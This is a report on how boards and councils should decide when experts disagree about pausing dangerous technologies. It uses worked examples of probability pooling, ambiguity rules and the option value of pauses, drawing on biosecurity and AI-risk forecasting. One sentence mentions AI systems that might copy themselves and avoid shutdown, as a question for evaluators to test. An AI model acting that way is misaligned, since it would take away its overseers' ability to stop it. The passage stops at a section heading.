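# How Boards Should Decide When Experts Disagree About Pausing or Accelerating a Dangerous Technology

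## The decision a divided board faces

Experts can disagree about whether to continue work on a technology that could bring large benefits but could also cause a catastrophe. In March 2012, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the United States government on biological research open to misuse, voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing a study of bird flu in ferrets after further revision, according to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). All the members had been able to read the same manuscript and question the same scientists.

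In this report, a board is any body with authority to decide, or formally advise on, whether work on a dangerous technology goes ahead, such as a company's directors, an agency panel or a city council. Its choice to proceed, proceed under conditions, pause or stop is a pacing decision. A pause is a temporary halt to defined work, with or without stated conditions for ending it. Some boards only advise. NSABB (2012), for example, explained in its public statement on the vote that its recommendations would go to the government for review. A divided advisory board can convey its disagreement to the decision-maker in a minority report, a written statement of the outvoted members' conclusion and reasons. A company board has no higher body to refer the disagreement to, so it has to end its meeting with an instruction to staff.

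### Why a board cannot simply defer

The usual advice to people outside a field is to believe the experts. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva accepts this advice, with qualifications, when experts agree. When experts contradict each other, at most one side can have knowledge, and a lay person who cannot tell which side that is should treat both positions as opinion.

A board might try to work out which expert is better. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how far a novice can do this with no view of the subject, or none that he or she trusts enough to judge the experts by. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. A board can look for similar indirect evidence about its advisers. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning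 the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about whether such efforts reliably lead a lay person to a better justified judgement.

Goldman argued against deciding by the number of experts on each side. Ten experts who all rely on one colleague's model may add little to that colleague's word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, so a lopsided count may still be worth something. Relying on the experts who have studied the danger most closely could also mislead a board. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The correlation doesn't show whether reading about safety may make experts more worried or whether experts who already worry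 are more likely to read about it.

Even a unanimous panel would leave part of the decision open. Fileva gives the example of the lockdowns of April 2020. Epidemiologists could predict infections, but they had no special knowledge of what isolation would do to people living alone or to the economy, and no special authority on how to weigh those harms against deaths from the virus. Similarly, a virologist who advises a board on a dangerous experiment may know how readily a strain spreads but know little about how competitors would respond to a ban.

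### Four sources of disagreement

Experts who give a board opposite advice may be disagreeing about different things, and an example with numbers makes the differences easier to see. A probability is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so two people can disagree by holding the same belief with different confidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

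Suppose a city council has to decide whether to license a virus laboratory. Everyone agrees that the laboratory's research would produce 10 units of benefit and that an escaped virus would do 1,000 units of harm. If the probability of an escape is *p*, the expected value of granting the licence is 10 − 1,000*p*, and the expected value of refusing it is zero. The two are equal when *p* is 1%. This 1% is the decision threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which stopping has the higher expected value.

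Advisers may disagree about *p* itself. One who puts it at 3% gets an expected value of −20 and says no, while one who puts it at 0.2% gets +8 and says yes. The council then needs better evidence about the probability. It might use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' numerical judgements. The organisers can score each expert on calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn. They can then pool the experts' probabilities, which means combining them into one by a stated formula.

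Real gaps can be much wider than the one in the example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and specialists spent eight weeks in 2023 considering the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. At the end, the median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

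The council should also examine the reasoning behind each number. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's tiny probability holds only if the argument for it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, of which about 10 in a million comes from the possible error.

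Now suppose that both advisers settle on 0.5%, but one of them counts an escape as a loss of 5,000 units, because the neighbours never agreed to bear the risk. With a loss of 1,000 the expected value is +5, and with a loss of 5,000 it is −15. More forecasting would waste the council's money, since the advisers already agree on the forecast. They disagree about how much weight the neighbours' lack of consent deserves, and they have no more standing on that question than the residents do. The council can debate it and vote, or put it to a panel of residents.

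The advisers might instead agree on the danger and the values but disagree about what a pause would achieve. Both put the risk at 3%, so neither would license the laboratory today. One expects that new air filters would cut the risk to 0.3% after a year's wait, raising the expected value to +7. She also stresses option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until the council knows more. The other expects the laboratory to move to a neighbouring town with looser rules, so that the region runs the same risk with less supervision. The council should get a schedule from the filter engineers and find out whether the other town would take the laboratory, because virologists are the wrong people to ask about the effects of a pause.

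Finally, the evidence may be so thin that nobody can narrow *p* beyond a range of 0.1% to 5%, which includes the threshold. One councillor says the laboratory must prove that it is safe, and another says the objectors must prove that it is dangerous. Douglas argues in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* that the amount of evidence a person should demand depends on the consequences of being wrong. In her example from toxicology, researchers who have data only on high doses of a chemical must choose a curve to estimate the harm from low doses. A straight line down to zero generally protects public health, while a curve with a safe threshold generally protects industry from needless regulation, and the data often fit both. A council can best handle this dispute by setting the rule before it knows which project the rule will help. NSABB had a rule that favoured open publication unless the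 information could be directly misused to cause serious near-term harm, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify, so the burden fell on whoever wanted to withhold a paper.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some evidence from AI on how often each of these disputes occurs. Koçak and colleagues used a group of language models to break down what guests said about AI risk on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 7,526 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk. In each pair they looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others went away. On average, 40% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and only 11% values. In a smaller set of arguments about AI companionship, by contrast, values made up about a third of all the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues suggest evidence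 over time for disputes about forecasts, research and critical tests for those about causes, and reframing or negotiation for those about values.

These shares probably do not apply directly to a boardroom. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. A board voting on a pause also has to settle who bears the burden of proof and whose losses count. The podcast guests were giving opinions about risk and did not have to vote, so they could leave both questions open.

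### Choices between yes and no

A board rarely has to choose between full speed and a permanent stop. The council in the example could do any of the following:

- License the laboratory under conditions, such as unannounced inspections.
- Approve the work in stages, starting with weakened strains and requiring a fresh vote before each more dangerous step.
- Narrow the scope, so that the laboratory may study samples from wild birds but may not alter how a virus spreads.
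- Impose a pause with an end date.
- Delay the licence until a named test is done, for instance until the new filters pass an independent trial.

These options differ in what happens if the council later deadlocks. A pause with an end date expires and the work goes ahead, while a delay tied to a test continues until the test is done. Councillors who disagree about the burden of proof will care a lot about this difference.

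NSABB used several intermediate options on the bird flu papers. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported that the board had at first recommended withholding key details. By the March vote, NSABB was also calling for a controlled-access system that would let health officials read results too risky to publish, and for a detailed analysis of risks and benefits before anyone ran more experiments of this type.

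An intermediate option helps most when it addresses what the members disagree about. The filter trial could help two councillors agree if their dispute is about the chance of an escape, but it would help much less if their dispute is about the neighbours' consent. Approval with a condition that nobody can enforce is effectively unconditional approval.

### Why experience does not settle the dispute

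In most fields a board could look up who has been right before. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein argue that experience produces reliable judgement only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders and neonatal intensive care nurses often meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters do not. In a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, such forecasters did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak.

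They add that experts are usually skilled at only some of the tasks in their field. Auditors can be good with hard accounting data but much worse at spotting fraud. The virologist may likewise have excellent judgement about mutations, after years of experiments that succeeded or failed within weeks, but no practice in estimating the chance of a pandemic.

Because catastrophes are rare, feedback on the decision is weak as well as slow. If the advisers' 3% and 0.2% are risks per year, the chance of the laboratory running for ten years without an escape is about 74% on the worried adviser's estimate and 98% on the relaxed adviser's. Ten years without an escape would therefore favour the relaxed adviser by only about 4 to 3. If the council refuses the licence, it won't get even this weak evidence, because the laboratory will never operate.

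*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off in substituting shorter-term questions. Researchers can score forecasts of near events rigorously, but the bearing of those events on a distant catastrophe is debatable, and the questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI, participants searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute, that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would detect dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. They also left open how much more to trust a group's forecasts about 2100 if it proves right about 2030.

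### Honest experts and dishonest ones

Most procedures a board can use on a divided panel assume that each expert reports what he or she believes and does not hide evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's project suggests that sincere people can still disagree widely. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, yet neither changed its views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other.

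A company scientist who owns shares and a campaigner whose charity raises money on the danger may both still be reporting their honest views. Douglas argues that values may properly affect how much evidence an expert demands before making a claim, but may not replace the evidence. Her warning signs that an expert's values have done damage are views that never shift when new evidence arrives, an inability to say what evidence would be convincing, and a record of suppressing unwelcome results. She does not count disagreement alone as a warning sign.

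The first two signs can appear in someone who is fooling himself, and a board can check for them by asking each expert, in writing and in advance, which finding would change their advice. A board that suspects suppression needs access to the raw data and an outside audit before it needs a better voting rule, because averaging a deliberately false estimate with the others distorts the result.

### What each kind of evidence can show

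A board can use decision theory to work out which choice follows from given probabilities and values, and how far a probability must move before the choice changes. These results are as certain as any other mathematics, but the inputs are not, and no theorem can establish whether busy committee members can apply the method.

Researchers score forecasts by collecting probabilities on questions that are later resolved and measuring how close each expert, or each formula for combining the experts' probabilities, came to the truth. This is the most direct way to find out whether one method of combining experts beats another, but it works only on questions whose answers become known. A board has to judge for itself how far the skill extends to events that have never happened.

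Researchers can randomly assign groups to different procedures in an experiment, which lets them credit any difference in results to the procedure. One group might have a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal regardless of personal belief, and another might have authentic dissent, which comes from someone who actually disagrees. However, the stakes are usually low, and the participants are often students working on an invented problem. Studies of professionals also differ in their standard of comparison. Kahneman and Klein note that laboratory researchers tend to compare professionals with the best available statistical formula, while field researchers compare them with their most successful colleagues, so the same person can look poor in one study and skilled in the other.

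Case histories have the real stakes that experiments lack. They include the arguments over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, over gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or enhanced properties, which are disputed when they could make a pathogen more dangerous) and over advanced AI. They also include governments' use of red teams, which are assigned to attack a proposal or its evidence, and blue teams, which are assigned to defend it. These records show what boards did under pressure and which rules they ignored. It is much harder to learn whether they chose well, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had voted the other way. If a board pauses and no disaster follows, the pause may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

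## From conflicting probabilities to a decision

A company board has to decide whether to run a project that would gain 100 units if it went well and lose 2,000 if it ended in catastrophe. Stopping is worth 0. The board's worried advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and its sceptical advisers put it at 0.12%. These probabilities are the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI, but the payoffs are illustrative.

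If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of going ahead is 100(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p*, or 100 − 2,100*p*. This is zero when *p* is 100/2,100, so the decision threshold is about 4.8%. The project has an expected value of −320 on the worried camp's figure and about +97 on the sceptical camp's. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the board needs a way to combine them.

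### Two ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it comes to (20% + 0.12%)/2, or about 10.1%. That is well above the threshold, so the board stops.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of these two numbers, or about 0.0173. This is a probability of about 1.7%, so the board goes ahead.

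The two formulas lead the board to opposite decisions from the same advisers' probabilities, and adjusting the weights may not help. For the board to stop, the worried camp needs more than about 23% of the weight under the linear pool and more than about 70% under the logarithmic pool. Between those weights, the decision depends on which formula the board uses.

Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) defends linear pooling as a fair procedure. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only method that bases the group's probability for an event solely on the members' probabilities for that event and also adopts any set of opinions they all share. A chair therefore cannot shift the group's figure for catastrophe by adding other questions to the agenda. But Dietrich and List do not think these properties make the pooled figure a good reflection of the evidence.

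Apart from fairness, another argument for the linear pool is based on uncertainty about which expert is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If the board believes that exactly one camp has the right number, and that each is equally likely to have it, the rules of probability require it to take half of 20% plus half of 0.12%.

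The main argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same answer whether the board pools the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose a safety test produces a bad result that is three times as likely if the project is heading for catastrophe as it would be otherwise. By Bayes's rule, everyone should triple their odds. The worried camp moves to about 43% and the sceptical camp to about 0.36%, so their linear pool is 21.6%. If the board had instead pooled first and then tripled the odds of its own 10.1%, it would have reached 25.1%. As Dietrich and List point out, someone who controls when the evidence comes out could exploit this difference. The logarithmic pool gives 4.9% in either order. Since 4.9% is just over the threshold, a board that went ahead at 1.7% would also know in advance that a result this bad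 should make it stop.

The logarithmic pool has a weakness: it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the sceptical camp cut its estimate tenfold, to 0.012%, the linear pool would barely move, but the logarithmic pool would fall to about 0.5%. That's fine if the sceptics have good evidence for the lower estimate. But as Ord and colleagues warn, a tiny probability is only as good as the argument for it. Suppose the sceptics allow a 5% chance that their argument fails and the worried camp is right. Their own estimate rises to 1.1%, and the logarithmic pool rises to 5.0%, which is enough to stop the project. If the worried camp makes the same allowance, the logarithmic pool is still 4.9%.

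Neither average is right if the experts have different evidence. Dietrich and List give the example of climate experts who start from a low probability and each reach 90% on independent private information. The group has more evidence than any one expert, so its probability should be above 90%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities here and adjusting for what everyone knew at the start. If the two camps had both started from 1% and then seen separate evidence, the combined probability would be about 2.9%. If they had started from 0.5%, it would be about 5.6%, so the decision would depend on the starting point.

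Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, shows how badly averaging probabilities can go wrong. Two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones, put it back, and keep the colour to themselves. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Someone who drew a white ball will say no, because the other ball was probably black. If both say no, both must have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even, though both called that unlikely. They could have worked this out themselves if they had heard each other's answers. A board should therefore get its experts to exchange estimates and evidence before it pools their estimates.

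The choice between the two averages depends on what kind of disagreement remains. The linear pool suits a panel that has split over which of two rival theories is true. The logarithmic pool is better when everyone has weighed the same evidence and no camp's number is simply the right one. Many panels will have a mix of the two kinds of disagreement. The board should at least choose its formula before it sees the numbers, because afterwards members can work out which formula gives the answer they want.

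### Averaging beliefs and values together

So far everyone has agreed that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000. If the members also disagree about that, the board could average their probabilities, average their values, and pick the option with the highest expected value. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, studied procedures like this one, which base the group's beliefs only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all the members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that only dictatorial procedures, in which the group takes its probabilities from a single member, always meet both requirements.

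*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) reaches a similar result from the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. If the group obeys those axioms and respects every unanimous preference, it has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's values. If it must also follow any preference that some members hold while the rest are indifferent, no method works. Both results need some technical conditions, mainly that members differ in their beliefs and values.

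Averaging directors' estimates can produce a decision that none of them supports. Suppose a research director thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 300, while a finance director thinks it has a 0.12% chance and would cause a loss of 20,000. Both value success at 100. The research director's expected value for going ahead is 80 − 60 = +20, and the finance director's is about +76, so both vote to proceed. But their average probability is 10.1% and their average loss is 10,150, so the expected value is about −931. Using the logarithmic pool for the probabilities raises it only to about −75. The board must either overrule a unanimous vote or give up averaging.

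Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity because the members prefer the same act for incompatible reasons. In his example, everyone in a small, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away the old way of life, and others because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life alone. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside body no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

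This seems right for the two directors as well, because their agreement could end once they talked. If the research director came to accept the finance director's estimate of the cost, her expected value would fall from +20 to −3,920. A board can easily check for this by having each member separately write down a probability and a cost before the vote. A unanimous vote deserves much more trust if the members' probabilities and costs also agree.

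Setting aside spurious agreement also removes the impossibility. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure he will win. They propose requiring a group to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. A group that follows this rule can be consistent, and it must average both beliefs and values linearly.

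However, a group that averages this way again mishandles new evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, supposes the duellists learn that one of them does not have a superior weapon after all. By Bayes's rule, the group's expected value for the duel should rise from −0.75 to about +0.08, and the group should now favour it. Averaging the men's updated probabilities gives −0.19, so the group stays opposed. Dietrich proves that, given a weak unanimity condition and continuity, a group can both maximise expected value and update correctly only if it averages values linearly and beliefs geometrically. A board that expects to revisit its decision as results come in therefore has a good reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

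Another way to avoid the impossibility, which Mongin explores in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, is to let the value of an outcome depend without restriction on the state of the world in which it occurs. This is less useful to a board, because the experts' preferences then no longer reveal their probabilities, which the board wanted to learn.

### Rules that do not need a single probability

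Some critics think a board should not pool such numbers at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is so unlike any past event that numerical estimates of its probability are not justified well enough for policymaking. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that, for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the events that need a probability. It recommends that analysts first write detailed disaster scenarios and then estimate their losses and probabilities.

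A less drastic response is to represent the disagreement as a range. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes models in which a group whose members assign probabilities of 20% and 40% holds the interval from 20% to 40%. The company board's interval would run from 0.12% to 20%. The board then needs a rule for acting on an interval, and there are several.

Under maxmin expected utility, the board values each option at the least favourable probability in the range and picks the option with the highest value. Going ahead is worth −320 at worst and stopping is worth 0, so the board stops.

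Under minimax regret, the board picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could end up worse off than if it had made the best choice. Going ahead would leave it 320 worse off than stopping if the worried camp is right, and stopping would leave it about 97 worse off than going ahead if the sceptical camp is right, so the board again stops. With two camps and two options, this rule always gives the same answer as an equal linear pool. The rule also tends to favour intermediate options. If the board could shrink the project so that the benefit and the danger fell in proportion, running it at about 23% of full size would cap the regret at about 75.

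Smooth ambiguity aversion is a more gradual rule. The board gives each camp a weight, calculates the expected value under each camp's probability, applies a curve that makes bad values count for more, and takes the weighted average. Without the curve, this is the same as the linear pool, and the board stops if the worried camp has more than 23% of the weight. With a curve such as −e^(−*x*/200), where *x* is the expected value, that threshold falls to about 9%. As the curve bends more sharply, the rule approaches maxmin.

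Under a precautionary principle, a board should guard against a serious threat before it has proof. Loose versions do not settle many cases, but a precise one might forbid any project if a credible estimate puts the risk of catastrophe above 0.1%, until the project's supporters show that the risk is lower. Here even the sceptical camp's estimate of 0.12% is too high, so the board stops, although the project is well worth doing by that estimate. The rule does not take the size of the benefit into account. It could also forbid both choices if stopping carries some risk of catastrophe too, for instance because the project might have prevented a pandemic.

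The table keeps the sceptical camp at 0.12% and shows how high the worried camp's estimate has to be before the board stops.

| Rule | Decision when the worried camp says 20% | Board stops once the worried camp's estimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | Go ahead | 68% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | Stop | 9.4% |
| Minimax regret | Stop | 9.4% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, equal weights and the curve above | Stop | 7.9% |
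| Maxmin expected utility | Stop | 4.8% |
| Precaution with a 0.1% limit | Stop | Any estimate, since 0.12% is already over the limit |

Worst-case rules are often criticised for handing the decision to the most alarmed expert, and maxmin plainly does this. Suppose nine advisers say 0.12% and one says 20%. The linear pool is about 2.1%, so a board using it would go ahead. Under maxmin the board would stop, even if there were ninety-nine sceptics instead of nine. Minimax regret has the same defect because it too depends only on the ends of the range. Any adviser who understands maxmin also knows that they can veto going ahead by giving an estimate of 5%.

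A defender of these rules can reply that the range should include only estimates that meet some standard of evidence. This helps, but much of the decision then depends on which estimates qualify, so the board should set the standard before it hears any of them. It could also use smooth ambiguity aversion, which lets a lone dissenter influence the decision without determining it.

The logarithmic pool has the opposite problem, so a board that worries about alarmists should also worry about overconfident optimists. If nine advisers put the probability at 10% and one puts it at one in a billion, the pool gives about 1.7%, and the board goes ahead against the advice of nine out of ten.

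### Separating evidence from ignorance

An expert who gives a probability of 20% may have studied the danger closely and found it moderately likely, or may have almost nothing to go on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends asking questions that distinguish these cases.

In Lohn's example, you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From those, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so your Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Two faces definitely do not have one, so the Plausibility of a star, which is whatever the evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance about the three faces you have not seen.

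To apply this to a catastrophe, an expert divides 100% between evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance. The expert's probability is the share for it divided by the shares for and against together. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could still have exactly the same Belief. The company's advisers could be in this position too:

- The worried camp might have 0.06% for, 0.24% against and 99.7% ignorance, which gives a probability of 20%.
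- The sceptical camp might have 0.06% for, 49.94% against and 50% ignorance, which gives 0.12%.

If so, the camps agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how strong the case against it is, and the board should spend its time asking the sceptics to show their evidence. The board could not have learned this from the two probabilities alone.

The brief is less helpful on how to combine the answers. Suppose both camps claim no ignorance. Yager's rule treats the conflict between them as ignorance, which gives a Belief of about 0.02% and a Plausibility of about 20%. Dempster's rule redistributes the conflict in proportion to what the camps agree on, which gives 0.03% for both Belief and Plausibility. But if each camp treats all the probability it doesn't assign to catastrophe as ignorance, the combined Belief is about 20% and the Plausibility is 100%. Both rules assume that the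 experts are independent, which they aren't if they have read the same reports. Lohn suggests a version of logarithmic pooling for that case.

Lohn admits that the methods can give varied and even paradoxical results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. The brief's stated aim is to describe and communicate risk better, with accuracy second. The results also may not settle the decision. The 4.8% threshold lies between Yager's 0.02% and 20%, so the board would still need something like maxmin to decide. It is still worth asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, since these two extra questions take almost no effort.

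### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers call people epistemic peers when they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elkin and Pettigrew review the debate about what peers should do when they disagree. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs. They need a reason that is independent of the disputed calculation, and without one they should give the two answers equal credence. Adam Elga also defends giving peers equal weight.

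Others disagree. Thomas Kelly first argued that a person who has reasoned well may stand firm. He later argued that whether to do so depends on the total evidence, which includes the disagreement itself. Jennifer Lackey describes a colleague who insists that 2 + 2 is not 4. She thinks the sensible conclusion is that he is not a peer on this question after all.

On the equal weight view, the board would fix equal weights in advance. Equal weights still do not settle the company's case, because averaging the probabilities of 20% and 0.12% gives 10.1%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 1.7%. On Kelly's later view, the board has to hear the arguments before it sets the weights, which may well be unequal. His earlier view is of little use to a board that has no opinion of its own to maintain.

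Christensen's independence test is a useful safeguard against discounting any expert whose number looks absurd, which Lackey's example might tempt a board to do. Each camp may think the other's number is absurd. Under the test, the board can mark an expert down for poor answers to calibration questions or for an error in a calculation, but not for being too worried or not worried enough.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a body of evidence supports only one probability. If it does, at least one of the camps has made a mistake, and it is worth paying someone to look for it. If the same evidence can reasonably support both 20% and 0.12%, more discussion may never produce agreement, and the board would do better to spend the time agreeing on a decision rule. Elkin and Pettigrew note that a pooled probability is often only a compromise for acting together, so a sceptical director can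 accept the 1.7% that the rule produces as the board's working figure and still believe 0.12%.

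## When a pause is worth its cost

So far the company board has compared only going ahead and stopping for good. If its members settle on a 4% chance of catastrophe, going ahead is worth 96% of 100 minus 4% of 2,000, or +16, so going ahead is the better choice in a one-time comparison.

This comparison ignores what the board could learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land when its future value is uncertain and nobody can restore it afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. A planner who waits a year can still build the road. Someone who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average ignores the value of keeping that choice open, and so makes irreversible choices too often.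 The OECD lists three conditions for this option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. Waiting therefore has no option value if the board has no prospect of learning anything, however large the danger.

Suppose a one-year pause costs the company 10 and has a probability *q* of revealing whether the project is dangerous. If the board learns the truth, it goes ahead only with a safe project, which is worth 96 on average. If it learns nothing, it goes ahead anyway, which is worth 16. The value of the pause is

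96*q* + 16(1 − *q*) − 10 = 80*q* + 6.

This exceeds 16 only if *q* is more than 12.5%. The 80, which is 4% of 2,000, is the expected loss the board would avoid by knowing the truth. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that an irreversible investment is worth making only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

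Information is worth most to a board that is close to its decision threshold. Learning the truth for certain would be worth about 34 to a board that goes ahead on the logarithmic pool's 1.7%, and about 90 to one that stops on the linear pool's 10.1%. Both should therefore prefer a pause that costs 10 if *q* is above about 30%, so boards that disagree about the formula can sometimes still agree to pause. But at the sceptical camp's 0.12%, even certain knowledge is worth only 2.4, so no pause costing 10 is worthwhile.

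### The case against waiting

The required *q* is the cost of the pause divided by 80. A pause that costs 40 needs a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and one that costs more than 80 is never worth it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delaying advanced AI could do enormous harm. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligent AI might cure. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, who may die on the operating table but will die without the operation. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch of superintelligence, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

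This figure depends heavily on how many years of life success would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also counts only people alive now, leaving out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper mostly supports abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complex view. Even a board that rejects the 97% should accept that the deaths of people waiting for a treatment are also irreversible, and should count those deaths against a pause.

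A pause may also never end. Scientists may take other jobs, or, as Bostrom warns, a short moratorium may become a permanent ban. If there is a 20% chance that the company can never restart, the pause is worth 0.8(80*q* + 16) − 10, and *q* has to be above about 21% to justify pausing.

Rivals can weaken the case for a pause much more. Suppose a competitor has a 50% chance of launching the same project during the year, and a dangerous version would do the same harm whoever launched it. The company's findings can then prevent the catastrophe only half the time, so *q* must be above 25%. If the competitor would also take half the company's benefit, *q* must be above 85%.

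| Circumstances | Pause beats going ahead if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| Pause costs 10 | 12.5% |
| Pause costs 40 | 50% |
| Pause costs 10, with a 20% chance that it never ends | 21% |
| Pause costs 10, with a 50% chance that a rival launches | 25% |
| The same, and the rival would take half the benefit | 85% |

The last objection is that *q* may be close to zero because people can learn about the danger only by doing the work. If so, the board should consider a small trial before it considers a pause.

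### Pausing or expanding in stages

Suppose the company runs the project at a tenth of its full size for a year. It collects a tenth of the benefit that a pause would delay, so the loss from delay is 9. If the project is dangerous, the trial does a tenth of the harm, 200, and has a probability *s* of exposing the danger before the full launch. The trial is worth 72*s* + 7. With a 50% chance of exposing the danger, it is worth 43, while a pause with a 20% chance of revealing the truth is worth 22. If the two chances were equal, the pause would be better whenever either option was worth doing.

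This calculation assumes that a small trial can cause only a small disaster. That is reasonable for a drug with side effects but not for a contagious virus, because a single escape could start a pandemic. If a dangerous project would cause the full loss of 2,000 even at a tenth of its size, the trial is worth only 7 however much the company learns from it, and the company would do better to go straight ahead or pause.

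Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who can learn both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They prove that this rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever extra information the developer has. Among rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The result assumes that the developer is biased only towards going too fast, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain than society does. When such a developer chooses to go slower than the cap, its caution benefits everyone. The model also assumes that the developer has no rivals and that the regulator can always enforce the cap.

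A tax on expected harm would be a softer control, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that it falls short when developers disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a restricted trial, and use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) adds that without a hard limit, losses can be arbitrarily large if a developer keeps learning just enough to stay optimistic when society would want to stop.

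### Economic models of the right pace

Economists have reached very different conclusions about how fast to go, mostly because of what they assume about learning.

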